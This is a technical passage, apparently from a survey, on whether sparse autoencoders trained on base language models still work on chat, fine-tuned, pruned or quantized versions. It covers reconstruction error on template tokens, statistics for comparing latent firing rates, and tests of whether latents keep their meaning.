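Excluding the BOS token is easy to defend, because its activation carries no information about the prompt. Excluding the tokens after the user's message is harder to defend. In the Gemma template, the last token before the reply is a line break, and *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reads the refusal direction from that token. Latents specific to chat models also often fire on template tokens. If a norm threshold or a rule about line breaks removes this position, the average over the remaining tokens doesn't cover the position where the SAE will be used.

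Papers exclude different tokens. Galichin and colleagues left out only the tokens for the start and end of a text when they trained their SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and left out the template tokens before the user's message. These tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. Later work may cite the resulting scores without mentioning the exclusions. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites the 2024 experiment and the results of Lieberum and colleagues to justify applying base-model SAEs to the same chat model.

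A filtered score is still useful if it is reported with the number of tokens removed from each group. The last template position needs its own score even when no filter removes it, because it is only one token in the prompt.

### Prompts and replies

In the 2024 experiment, the researchers scored Mistral's prompts and replies separately, inserting each SAE only at the positions being scored and keeping the outlier filter. The gap in explained variance between the native and the reused SAE was 4.7 points on the replies, against 8.3 on the Pile. Both SAEs did worse on the replies than on the Pile, and even the native one left almost half of the variance unexplained, so most of the error on the replies did not come from reuse. Both had been trained only on the Pile, and conversations were new to them. Reconstruction was also worse on the prompts than on the Pile.

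Lieberum and colleagues ran a larger test on Gemma 2 9B. They trained the native SAEs on pretraining documents wrapped in the chat template, and ran the test on 1,024 of the chat model's replies to prompts from a fine-tuning dataset. Inserting a base-model SAE raised the loss by almost as little as inserting a native one, but the gap in FVU was wider. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing those features would raise FVU but barely change the loss. This explanation fits the results, though a feature with little effect on next-token prediction on average can still determine whether the model refuses.

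They also tried to close the gap by rescaling the chat model's activations to the base model's average norm. This lowered L0 for individual SAEs but made the trade-off between sparsity and error very slightly worse, so a general change in scale doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Loss is a poor measure on user messages. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting the base-model SAE sometimes lowered loss there, and they suggest this is because fine-tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write. Loss is not much better inside the template, where most of the next tokens are fixed text. For both user and template tokens, the SAE's effect on predictions of the reply is more informative. Similar losses still don't guarantee that the SAE preserves a given direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports similar losses for base and chat SAEs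 on a Gemma chat model, on ordinary text, harmful prompts and replies, although the base SAE reconstructed the refusal direction less accurately (a cosine of 0.86, against 0.98 for the chat SAE).

### Template tokens are hard even without reuse

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the error on special tokens, the control tokens of the chat template. They trained every SAE on the chat model itself, so they compared training recipes and did not test reuse. Their results still show how much the training text matters for these tokens.

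The first recipe joins pretraining documents and cuts them into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The second does the same with conversations. The third, which the authors call FAST and which they presented at the ICML 2026 conference, puts each conversation into the chat template and processes it separately. Each SAE learned from about 41 million tokens, and the error comes from 5,000 other conversations. The paper gives the base-2 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a difference of 1 means a factor of two. Its headline figures for special tokens are 5.1985 for the first recipe and 0.6468 for FAST, for ReLU SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Converted back, the results for that layer are:

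| Recipe | Squared error, all tokens | Squared error, special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text in blocks | 4.0 | 36.7 |
| Conversations in blocks | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| FAST | 2.6 | 1.6 |

FAST reduced the error 23-fold on special tokens and only 1.5-fold overall. Most of that improvement came from the choice of data. Switching from pretraining text to conversations cut the special-token error by a factor of 13, and processing conversations separately cut it by a further 1.8. The effect was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 20, where FAST had 3.4 times less special-token error than the first recipe. (These errors are not divided by any variance. The recipes are comparable on the same tokens, but the ninefold difference between the two columns in the first row may partly reflect larger activations on special tokens.)

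A native dictionary trained on plain text is therefore a weak control for testing reuse. It can fail on template tokens just as the reused one does, and the comparison would then show no difference. A native dictionary is a useful control on these tokens only if its training data includes conversations in the chat template.

An SAE can also have lower squared error on special tokens but change the model's predictions more. Li and colleagues measured how much inserting each SAE changed the model's output probabilities at these tokens, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the JumpReLU SAE from FAST had 37 times less squared error on special tokens than the one trained on conversations in blocks, but its KL divergence was about 50 times larger (0.0015 against 0.00003). Both shifts are small, and FAST did better in most other configurations.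 Still, this result is a reason to run the insertion test on each group of tokens as well as computing its error.

### New text or a new model?

A higher error on replies or template tokens could come from the target model or simply from text unlike the SAE's training data. Galichin and colleagues separated the two by applying the same base-model SAEs in three settings. Let $F(m, t)$ be the FVU on model $m$ and text $t$. Then

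$$F(\text{chat}, \text{chat}) - F(\text{base}, \text{base}) = \underbrace{F(\text{base}, \text{chat}) - F(\text{base}, \text{base})}_{\text{new text}} + \underbrace{F(\text{chat}, \text{chat}) - F(\text{base}, \text{chat})}_{\text{new model}}.$$

They trained TopK SAEs, with $k = 100$, on three layers of each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base text came from SlimPajama, a collection of pretraining text, and the chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with chatbots. Moving from base text to chat text raised FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%.

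Galichin and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If FVU started at 20%, percentage-point increases would raise it to 25% and then to about 27.5%, while relative increases would raise it to 21% and then to about 21.5%. In either case, the new text raised FVU about twice as much as the new model did.

Each FVU is divided by its own variance, so part of an increase may come from a change in variance. If the variance falls from 100 to 75 while the squared error stays at 15, FVU rises from 15% to 20%. Reporting the squared errors too would help. The split may also depend on the order of the steps, because the effect of the new model was measured only on chat text. Testing the chat model on base text would show whether the effect is similar there.

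Native SAEs scored about 9% better than the reused ones on the chat model. But the native SAEs were trained on chat text, so this gap again reflects differences in both training text and model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text would help separate the two effects.

Galichin and colleagues also ran both models on the same SlimPajama tokens and selected those whose activations differed most between the models, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, they divided the reused SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. An SAE that missed the change entirely would normally score about 1 or more, so the reused SAEs captured at least part of it. But the ratio averages over many features on ordinary text, so losing one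 feature would hardly affect it.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little increase in FVU at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. That would explain why changing the model had little effect, but it is less clear why it would help an SAE trained only on SlimPajama reconstruct chat text.

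Massive activations are another possible explanation. Delisle and Tan found that in Qwen-2.5-7B, one component still holds 99.7% of the variance after the first position is excluded. If the same is true here, a 5-point rise in FVU across all the other directions would raise the total by only 0.015 points. It may not be, because the two papers used different text and not quite the same layers. Recomputing FVU without the largest component would show whether this explanation is right.

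The three-way comparison is harder to interpret for template tokens. A base model has usually had little or no training on the template, so its activations there may be unusual for reasons unrelated to the SAE. When Galichin and colleagues studied refusal, they instead gave the base model a plain format with a line break after the instruction, and used the activation at that line break. The two models therefore received different tokens, and a difference in error could come from the format. A native dictionary trained on templated conversations avoids this problem because both SAEs can reconstruct the same activations.

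## What if latents stop firing or fire at a new rate?

Comparing how often each latent fires on the source and target models identifies which latents have changed, while splitting the error by token shows only where the reused dictionary fails. Neither method needs training. Comparing firing rates can also detect changes that leave no residual error, such as a feature that now spreads over several latents.

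### How to compare firing rates

Run both models on exactly the same tokens and record the value $f_i$ of every latent at each of the $N$ positions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives formulas for a latent's firing rate and its mean strength when it fires:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_n) > 0], \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_n f_i(x_n)}{\sum_n \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_n) > 0]}.$$

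If $c_i^S$ and $c_i^T$ are the numbers of tokens on which the latent fires in the source and target models, the change in rate is

$$\ell_i = \log_2 \frac{c_i^T + 0.5}{c_i^S + 0.5}.$$

Adding half a firing to each count keeps the ratio finite when one of them is zero. A latent that fires on 400 tokens in the source and 100 in the target has an $\ell_i$ of about −2, because its count fell to a quarter.

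The results to report are the spread of $\ell_i$, the change in mean strength, and the numbers of newly dead and newly dense latents. A newly dead latent fires in the sample on the source model but never on the target. A newly dense latent fires on more than a fixed share of tokens, such as 10%, only on the target. Dense latents matter because they can dominate an explanation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total latent activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

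Both counts need a baseline from the source model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that native SAEs of one design had anywhere from under 5% to over 95% dead latents, depending on the model. The worst cases were vision and protein models, and every language model tested could have an SAE with no dead latents.

In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent's mean strength when it fires can rise even though its pre-activations fall. Suppose a latent with a threshold of 1.0 fires at 1.2 on half of its tokens and at 5.0 on the other half. If fine-tuning lowers every pre-activation by 0.3, the weak firings disappear and the strong ones drop to 4.7, so mean strength rises from 3.1 to 4.7. Comparing strength only on tokens where the latent fires in both models shows the drop, from 5.0 to 4.7.

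### How many tokens it takes to call a latent dead

If a latent fires independently on each token with rate $r$, the probability that it stays silent over $N$ tokens is

$$(1 - r)^N \approx e^{-rN}.$$

A latent that fires at rate $r$ per token has a chance of about $e^{-rN}$ of never firing in $N$ tokens. If it fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, it has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000 tokens. For a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once, $e^{-rN}$ must be 0.05, which gives $N \approx 3/r$, or 300,000 tokens.

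The same formula gives an upper limit on how often a latent that seems dead could be firing. If it doesn't fire in a million tokens, its rate is probably below 3 per million. If it fired 100 times per million tokens on the source model, its rate has probably fallen at least 33-fold. This estimate is more informative than calling the latent dead, because that label depends on how many tokens are sampled. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts a latent as dead only if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens on average would almost never meet that definition, but it would look dead in 90% of samples of 100,000 tokens.

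Using different text for the two models would make many latents look newly dead when they aren't. Suppose the target model is identical to the source, and 2,000 latents each fire on 1 in 100,000 tokens. With a separate sample of 100,000 tokens for each model, about 465 of these latents would fire in the source's sample but not in the target's, and would count as newly dead. If both models were run on the same tokens, none would.

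Running both models on the same text also makes the comparison of firing rates more precise. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens in each model, and 90 of those tokens are the same. The standard error of the ratio between the two rates is about 4.5%, compared with 14% if each model were run on a separate sample of text.

### Thousands of latents and correlated tokens

Testing each latent at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag about 820 latents in an SAE with 16,384 if none had changed. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of latents, so the test flags a latent only if $p < 0.000003$.

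The test uses only the tokens where the latent fires in one model and not the other. If the latent's rate has not changed, each of these tokens is equally likely to be one where it fires in the source or one where it fires in the target. When it fires in the source on all $n$ of them, the two-sided $p$-value is $2 \times 2^{-n}$, which falls below the corrected level at $n = 20$. The test can therefore detect that a latent has stopped firing in the target only if it fired on at least 20 tokens in the source. A latent that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens needs about 2 million tokens to reach that count. For an SAE with 262,144 latents, the minimum rises only to 24 firings.

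Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged latents, which is usually enough for deciding which ones to inspect. With several million tokens, even tiny changes in the firing rates of common latents will be flagged by either method. Also requiring a minimum change, such as a halved or doubled rate, helps keep the list useful.

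These calculations treat tokens as independent, but latents often fire in bursts. A latent for chess may fire ten times in an article about chess and never in the next thousand articles. If each relevant document produces ten firings, then 300,000 tokens at a rate of 1 in 100,000 contain on average three firings but only 0.3 relevant documents. The chance of seeing no firings rises from 5% to 74%, and a tester needs 3 million tokens to bring it back to 5%.

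The remedy is to apply the test above to documents instead of tokens, counting each document where the latent fires more often in one model than in the other. Detecting that a latent has stopped firing completely then takes 20 relevant documents. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* handles uncertainty in a similar way. It pairs the token positions of two models and groups them into blocks of 1,024 tokens. Whole documents are safer when they are longer than a block, because neighbouring blocks may share a topic.

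### What L0 can and can't reveal

L0 is the sum of all the firing rates:

$$L_0 = \sum_i r_i.$$

In a TopK SAE, the latents' firing rates always sum to $k$. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a new latent can become active only if another drops out. If $k$ is 50 and a previously silent latent starts to fire on every token, the rates of all the others must sum to 49 instead of 50. They fall by an average of 2%, although their own features haven't changed. A single large rise together with many small falls therefore suggests that the latents are competing for the $k$ active slots.

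In a JumpReLU SAE, the sum can change. The results for Gemma 3 1B in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* show when it changed. The last column gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text.

| Pruning | Weights removed | L0 | FVU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.4 | 1.1% | 64 |
| Magnitude | 20% | 10.2 | 1.5% | 94 |
| Magnitude | 30% | 10.0 | 2.4% | 333 |
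| Magnitude | 50% | 4.5 | 7.7% | over 1,000,000 |
| Wanda | 30% | 10.4 | 1.6% | 822 |
| Wanda | 50% | 11.0 | 2.4% | 34,020 |

The large fall in L0, from 11.4 to 4.5, happened in a model that no longer worked. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so giving each one the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 262,000. The pruned model's perplexity was even higher, so its failure could be detected without an SAE.

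The last row is more worrying. Wanda at 50% raised perplexity about 530-fold, but L0 fell by just 4% and FVU rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. The paper concludes from the FVU that existing SAEs can still be used on models pruned this way. The reconstruction may well be accurate, but the model's predictions have collapsed, so some latents probably behave differently. Some firing rates may have risen while others fell, leaving their sum, L0, nearly the same. Rates for individual latents would show whether this happened.

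Pruning can lower or raise L0. On Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning at 50% lowered it from 89.4 to 57.9, while Wanda at 50% raised it to 111.9. FVU rose in both cases, from 26.7% to 53.3% with magnitude pruning and to 37.3% with Wanda. A change in L0 in either direction is therefore a reason to look at individual latents, and a stable L0 is weak evidence that they are unchanged.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B after Wanda pruning removed half of the weights. On average, the reused SAEs performed nearly as well as native ones. Their measurements include each latent's density, which identifies latents that never fire or fire too often, but they caution that such measures are insufficient on their own.

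Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, can also damage latents even when the model's own scores improve. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), storing the weights of Gemma-2-2B as 7-bit integers slightly improved perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the active SAE latents. The damage increased gradually as the number of bits fell. The 18.7% figure is more serious if an equally large random change to the activations would degrade far fewer latents.

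### Do rare latents survive better?

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports that rare latents tend to survive pruning better than frequent ones. For this test, the researchers trained new TopK SAEs on the original and pruned models. They counted a latent as surviving if its decoder direction and one in the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine of at least 0.7. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell steadily from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. The paper recommends checking frequent latents first.

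This result may come partly from the choice of random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on fewer than 4% of latents, yet SAEs for the original and pruned models matched on 52% in the example above. A pruned model can't be more like the original than the original is like itself, so the 52% is probably high because both SAEs used the same seed and so started from the same random weights. A rare latent receives fewer training updates and may stay closer to its starting point. Repeating the test with different seeds for the two models would show how much of the pattern remains. For now, it is safer to check latents at all firing rates, with enough text for the rare ones.

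### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra provides evidence that latents can change when activations seem not to. He fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, then ran each copy and the original on the same held-out examples. He measured the cosine similarity between the two models' activations and, separately, between their latent values, averaging each over tokens. The table gives the final similarities, with latent values from SAEs that have 262,144 latents each.

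| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest value, where its results table has 0.557.)

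Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning. But a cosine of 0.96 is not as close to 1 as it looks. For two vectors of equal length, it means that the difference between them is 28% as long as either one:

$$\frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1 - 0.96)} \approx 0.28.$$

The cosine also includes any component that is the same on every token. If such a component makes up 96% of an activation's squared length, fine-tuning could replace the other 4% with something unrelated and the cosine would still be 0.96. A fairer comparison would subtract the mean activation first.

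Better measures of the raw activations do seem to detect the drift. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, subtracted the mean from the activations, and measured the average angle between their main directions of variation before and after fine-tuning. This angle correlated almost perfectly with the distance between the SAE's latent values on the two models. Both quantities grow during fine-tuning, which would produce a high correlation anyway. Still, the result suggests that the overall amount of drift can be measured without an SAE. The SAE is more useful for identifying which latents changed.

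### How thresholds exaggerate small changes

Part of the gap between activations and latents probably comes from the thresholds. Suppose seven latents have JumpReLU thresholds of 1.0. The first has a pre-activation of 3.0 in both models. From one model to the other, the pre-activations of three others fall from 1.1 to 0.9, and those of the last three rise from 0.9 to 1.1. The cosine between the two sets of pre-activations is 0.99. After the threshold is applied, three latents have stopped firing and three others have started, and the cosine is 0.71.

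This is close to Chopra's values for mathematics and refusal, so a low latent cosine could come from many small movements across thresholds. The size of the activation change doesn't explain all of his results, though. At layer 22, tool calling moved the activations slightly more than refusal training did (cosine 0.976 against 0.980), but it changed the latents much less (0.873 against 0.707). The direction of the change may matter, or the result may reflect the texts used, since each task had its own test examples and tool calling had only 13.

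Chopra's flip-rate test looks for the directions of change that switch the most latents on or off:

1. Subtract the source activation from the fine-tuned one at every token, then subtract the average difference.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ of what remains. Keep enough of them to explain 90% of the variance, up to a maximum of 50.
3. Shift 500 source activations along one direction $v_i$ by one standard deviation, $\varepsilon_i$.
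4. Count how many latents switch on or off per token. This is the flip rate of that direction.

The shift moves a latent's pre-activation by $\varepsilon_i\, w \cdot v_i$, where $w$ is its encoder direction. The latent flips only if its threshold lies between the old value and the new one. If the threshold is 1.0, a latent at 1.05 needs a shift of only 0.05 to flip, while one at 4.0 needs a shift of 3.0. The flip rate therefore depends on how many latents are near their thresholds as well as on what fine-tuning changed.

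The test needs a control that shifts the same activations by the same distance in random directions, drawn to resemble ordinary variation in the source model. Chopra compares the drift directions only with one another and picks out those with unusually high flip rates. If random shifts flipped as many latents, the flip rate would mostly reflect the size of the shift. The test also misses any shift that is the same on all tokens, because the first step removes it.

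One of his conclusions doesn't follow from the counts. For refusal training, he reports 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and infers that safety training acts unusually early in the model. But he kept the ten most-flipped latents for each outlier direction, and every count equals ten times the number of outlier directions. The counts therefore reflect three outlier directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents flipped. The categories also rest on few latents. For example, the 40% that he labels as code at layer 22 after training on logical inference is four latents out of ten.

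Changes in the text provide another useful baseline. Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun in a short prompt and measured what fraction of the latents active on the noun disappeared:

$$R = \frac{|F_{\text{before}} \setminus F_{\text{after}}|}{|F_{\text{before}}|},$$

where $F$ is the set of active latents. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but they found that the active latents changed much more than people's judgements of meaning would suggest. The same formula works for comparing two models on the same token. If fine-tuning removes no more latents than one added adjective does, the loss is hard to interpret as damage.

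Some changes in latents do seem to reflect what a model learned. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applies one SAE to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. The 100 most-changed latents accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, whereas zeroing random latents had little effect. But most latents in a large SAE fire rarely, so zeroing random ones usually removes very little. A better control would be random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the most-changed ones.

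### Evidence from image models

The same problem occurs outside language models, for example in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People often adapt CLIP with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to the weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, compares a general-purpose SAE on the original CLIP, the same SAE on the adapted model, and an SAE trained on the adapted model with images from the new domain. Reusing the SAE became unreliable as the images grew less like ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Reconstruction error, sparsity and the pattern of latent use all got worse, and latents became less specific to one class of image. Retraining the SAE recovered much of the loss.

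This gain may come from the new training data as well as the new model, as with the native SAEs for chat models. The paper also proposes a score that penalises latents for firing broadly across classes, because scores based only on a latent's strongest examples can miss broad firing. Counting newly dense latents also helps to avoid missing it.

An earlier study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, found less change. Latent activations differed only slightly between the original and adapted CLIP, and concepts already present in the original explained most of the improvement on common tasks. The adapted CLIP used prompt-based adaptation, which typically trains extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The adaptation method or the choice of images could explain the difference in results.

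### What a silent latent can mean

If a latent fires on the source model but never on the target, the target may no longer represent the feature, or may represent it along a different direction that the old encoder doesn't detect. Another possibility is that the test text contains no examples of the feature.

Running both models on the same tokens largely rules out the last explanation for any latent that fired in the source model, but it doesn't help with latents that were silent in both. For example, a latent for declining harmful requests may never fire on web text, so we can't tell from its silence there whether it would still work in a conversation. The test text therefore has to include the situations the SAE will be used to study.

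Pre-activations can narrow down the rest. Bolik and colleagues interpret a near-zero pre-activation in a lost latent as weak alignment with the encoder direction, and a strongly negative one as suppression. For a reused SAE, it helps to compare the latent's pre-activation in the target model on tokens where it fired on the source with its usual level on other tokens. If it is still clearly higher on the tokens where it fired on the source, the encoder is detecting something that the threshold filters out. In a TopK SAE, the latent may have just missed the top $k$.

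For example, suppose a feature has strength 4.0, its latent has a threshold of 2.5, and the pre-activation is normally zero when the feature is absent. If fine-tuning rotates the feature by 60 degrees, the pre-activation becomes $4.0 \times \cos 60° = 2.0$. The latent stops firing even though the model represents the feature as strongly as before, but the encoder still partly detects the feature, since the pre-activation is above zero. If the rotation is 90 degrees, the pre-activation is zero, the same as if the feature were absent.

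Some latents in an SAE trained on a chat model may never fire on the base model. Fine-tuning may have created the features these latents detect, or the base model may already have represented them along different directions. Telling these cases apart requires a second SAE trained on the base model.

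## Does a latent that still fires mean the same thing?

A latent can fire at the same rate in both models, say on 100 tokens per million, but on different sets of tokens, so its old label might be wrong. A latent that now fires for a different reason is called repurposed. A latent can also fire on new tokens for its old reason. For example, a latent for apologies will fire more often in a chat model that apologises more, and its label is still correct. The usual tests check when the latent fires, what it does to the output, and whether a few latents are still enough to identify a known concept.

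### Correlating activations on the same tokens

The simplest test runs both models on the same text and correlates the latent's values over all tokens $t$:

$$\rho_i = \text{Corr}_t\big(f_i(x_t^S),\; f_i(x_t^T)\big).$$

Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) made early use of this test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* They applied base-model SAEs to a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code and to MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. For each pair of base and fine-tuned models, they sampled 1,000 latents, excluding those that almost never fired or fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

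They also measured logit similarity, which is meant to compare a latent's effect on the output in the two models. For each model, they multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Logit similarity is the correlation between the two resulting lists of scores.

| | Gemma-2b, Python | Mistral-7B, mathematics |
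|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between the models' activations | 0.669 | 0.965 |
| Variance explained on the base model | 97% | 68% |
| Variance explained on the fine-tuned model | −1,027% | 58% |
| Mean activation similarity of latents | 0.39 | 0.958 |
| Mean logit similarity of latents | 0.952 | 0.9996 |

The failure on Gemma was predictable because the Python version started from the same chat model on which reuse had already failed. About 10% of its sampled latents still had an activation similarity above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues could not say whether this was more than noise and did not read any of the passages to check.

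Gemma's high logit similarity, 0.952, is almost no evidence that the latents kept their meaning. A reused SAE has the same decoder directions on both models, so the two lists can differ only if the unembedding matrix has changed. The score would be just as high if the latents fired at random. Kutsyk and colleagues realised this after publishing and added a correction.

Mistral's activation similarity of 0.958 is better evidence, although strong firings dominate a correlation. Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on 10 tokens and at strength 1 on another 90, and only the 10 strong firings survive in the target. If the latent is silent on nearly all other tokens, the correlation is

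$$\frac{1000}{\sqrt{1090 \times 1000}} \approx 0.958,$$

the same as the Mistral average, even though 90% of the firings have gone. This may do little harm, since weak firings are often hard to interpret anyway. The correlation also ignores a uniform change in strength, so a latent that fires at half its old strength everywhere scores 1. It therefore helps to report the share of firing tokens that the two models have in common, and the ratio of strengths on those tokens.

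The choice of text also matters. Kutsyk and colleagues used only the text the SAEs were trained on. A latent could behave the same on that text but have a new role in conversations, so the test should include the kind of text people will use the SAE on.

### Top examples and effects on the output

A correlation measures how much the firing pattern has changed, but someone still has to check whether the label fits. They can collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly in each model, mix them, and ask a person or a language model which ones match the label. The judge should not know which model each passage came from. The sample should also include passages on which the latent fires weakly or fires only in the target model, because a new meaning may appear there first.

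Even on the source model, top examples can make a latent look more reliable than it is. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes TopK latents whose top examples look coherent but which stop firing when someone rewords a passage without changing its meaning. The rate at which this happens on the source model is therefore a useful baseline. If a latent stops firing on 30% of reworded passages in the source model, the same rate on the same passages in the target is weak evidence that its meaning has changed.

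Subtracting a latent's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation and running the remaining layers shows how the latent affects next-token probabilities. This leaves the residual error in place, so only the latent's contribution changes. Comparing the probability changes in the two models, token by token, can reveal a latent that fires on its old tokens but no longer influences the output in the same way, which logit similarity cannot detect. Removing almost anything has some effect, so the tester also removes other latents of similar strength as a control. A different effect doesn't prove that the latent has a new meaning, because fine-tuning may have changed only the later layers that use it.

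### Does fine-tuning mostly repurpose existing latents?

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones activate, which they call feature drift. Their evidence includes two ratios, computed on 10 million tokens of pretraining text run through both the base and chat models. They rescaled the activations to correct for an overall difference in magnitude between the models, then kept only the tokens described earlier, on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9.

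The Explained Ratio is the one described earlier, which compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two activations:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}.$$

The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of active latents, $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$, on the same token:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

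ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep 100 latents active per token, so if the models share $m$ of them, IR is $m/(200 - m)$. An IR of 0.1 to 0.5 therefore corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared latents out of 100.

Galichin and colleagues conclude from a low IR that fine-tuning has reallocated the features. They rule out the possibility that the SAE just represents the chat model badly, because FVU was only 7–9% worse on that model.

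However, that FVU is an average over conversations, while IR covers the most-changed tokens of pretraining text. ER covers those tokens too, but the same ratio can correspond to very different errors. For two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so an ER of 0.5 means an error of 10%. If the cosine is 0.5, the same ER means an error of 50%.

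A bigger problem is that a new feature could produce the same results. In the earlier example of a feature spread over four latents, the SAE reconstructed the change exactly, although none of the latents represented it. ER would be 0, and IR would fall because four extra latents fired. A fixed dictionary can only express a new feature through its existing latents, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that fine-tuning added nothing. Galichin and colleagues cite work in which a dictionary trained on both models at once had features specific to the fine-tuned model, including features for tool use and apologies.

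### How much overlap to expect from a small change

A low IR also has to be compared with a baseline, because a small change in the activation can replace many latents near the cutoff. Suppose 60 of the 100 active latents fire at 4.0 and the other 40 at 0.5, with many inactive latents just below them. If a small shift replaces all 40 weak latents with others of the same strength, IR is $60/140 = 0.43$, well inside the range that Galichin and colleagues report. But if the decoder directions are orthogonal and have length one, the weak latents contribute only about 1% of the reconstruction's squared length.

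Weighting the overlap by strength makes it less sensitive to such swaps:

$$\text{IR}_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(f_i^{\text{base}}, f_i^{\text{chat}})}{\sum_i \max(f_i^{\text{base}}, f_i^{\text{chat}})}.$$

In the example, this gives $240/280 = 0.86$.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some evidence that selection is this fragile. It examines SAEs that add random noise to their latents, so the active set can change while the model and text stay the same. At the lowest noise level, the overlap, computed the same way as IR, was only 0.29 for a TopK SAE (chance would give 0.067) and 0.71 for a JumpReLU SAE. The 0.29 can't serve as the baseline for fine-tuning, because the noise also made the TopK reconstruction noticeably worse and these SAEs differ from ordinary ones.

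Random shifts over the same distance, the control suggested earlier for Chopra's flip-rate test, would also provide a baseline for IR. The distance has to match because the filter selects large changes. At a cosine of 0.9, the difference between two activations of equal length is already 45% as long as either of them. If IR is no lower after fine-tuning than after these shifts, the low overlap reflects the size of the change and is little evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning.

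Even an unusually low IR would show only that different latents fire. Showing that a particular latent has changed its meaning requires testing its examples or effects. Galichin and colleagues come closer to this in a separate study of refusal. The ratios do support the narrower claim that the base dictionary captures part of what fine-tuning changes, using a different mix of latents.

### Probing for a known concept

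Probing starts from a concept with known examples, such as news stories about sport. The version that Gupte and colleagues use, from SAEBench, works as follows:

1. Collect 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut each to 128 tokens.
2. Average every latent's value over the tokens of each text.
3. Rank the latents by how much their mean value differs between texts with and without the concept.
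4. Train a classifier on the top 1, 2 or 5 latents, and another on all of them.
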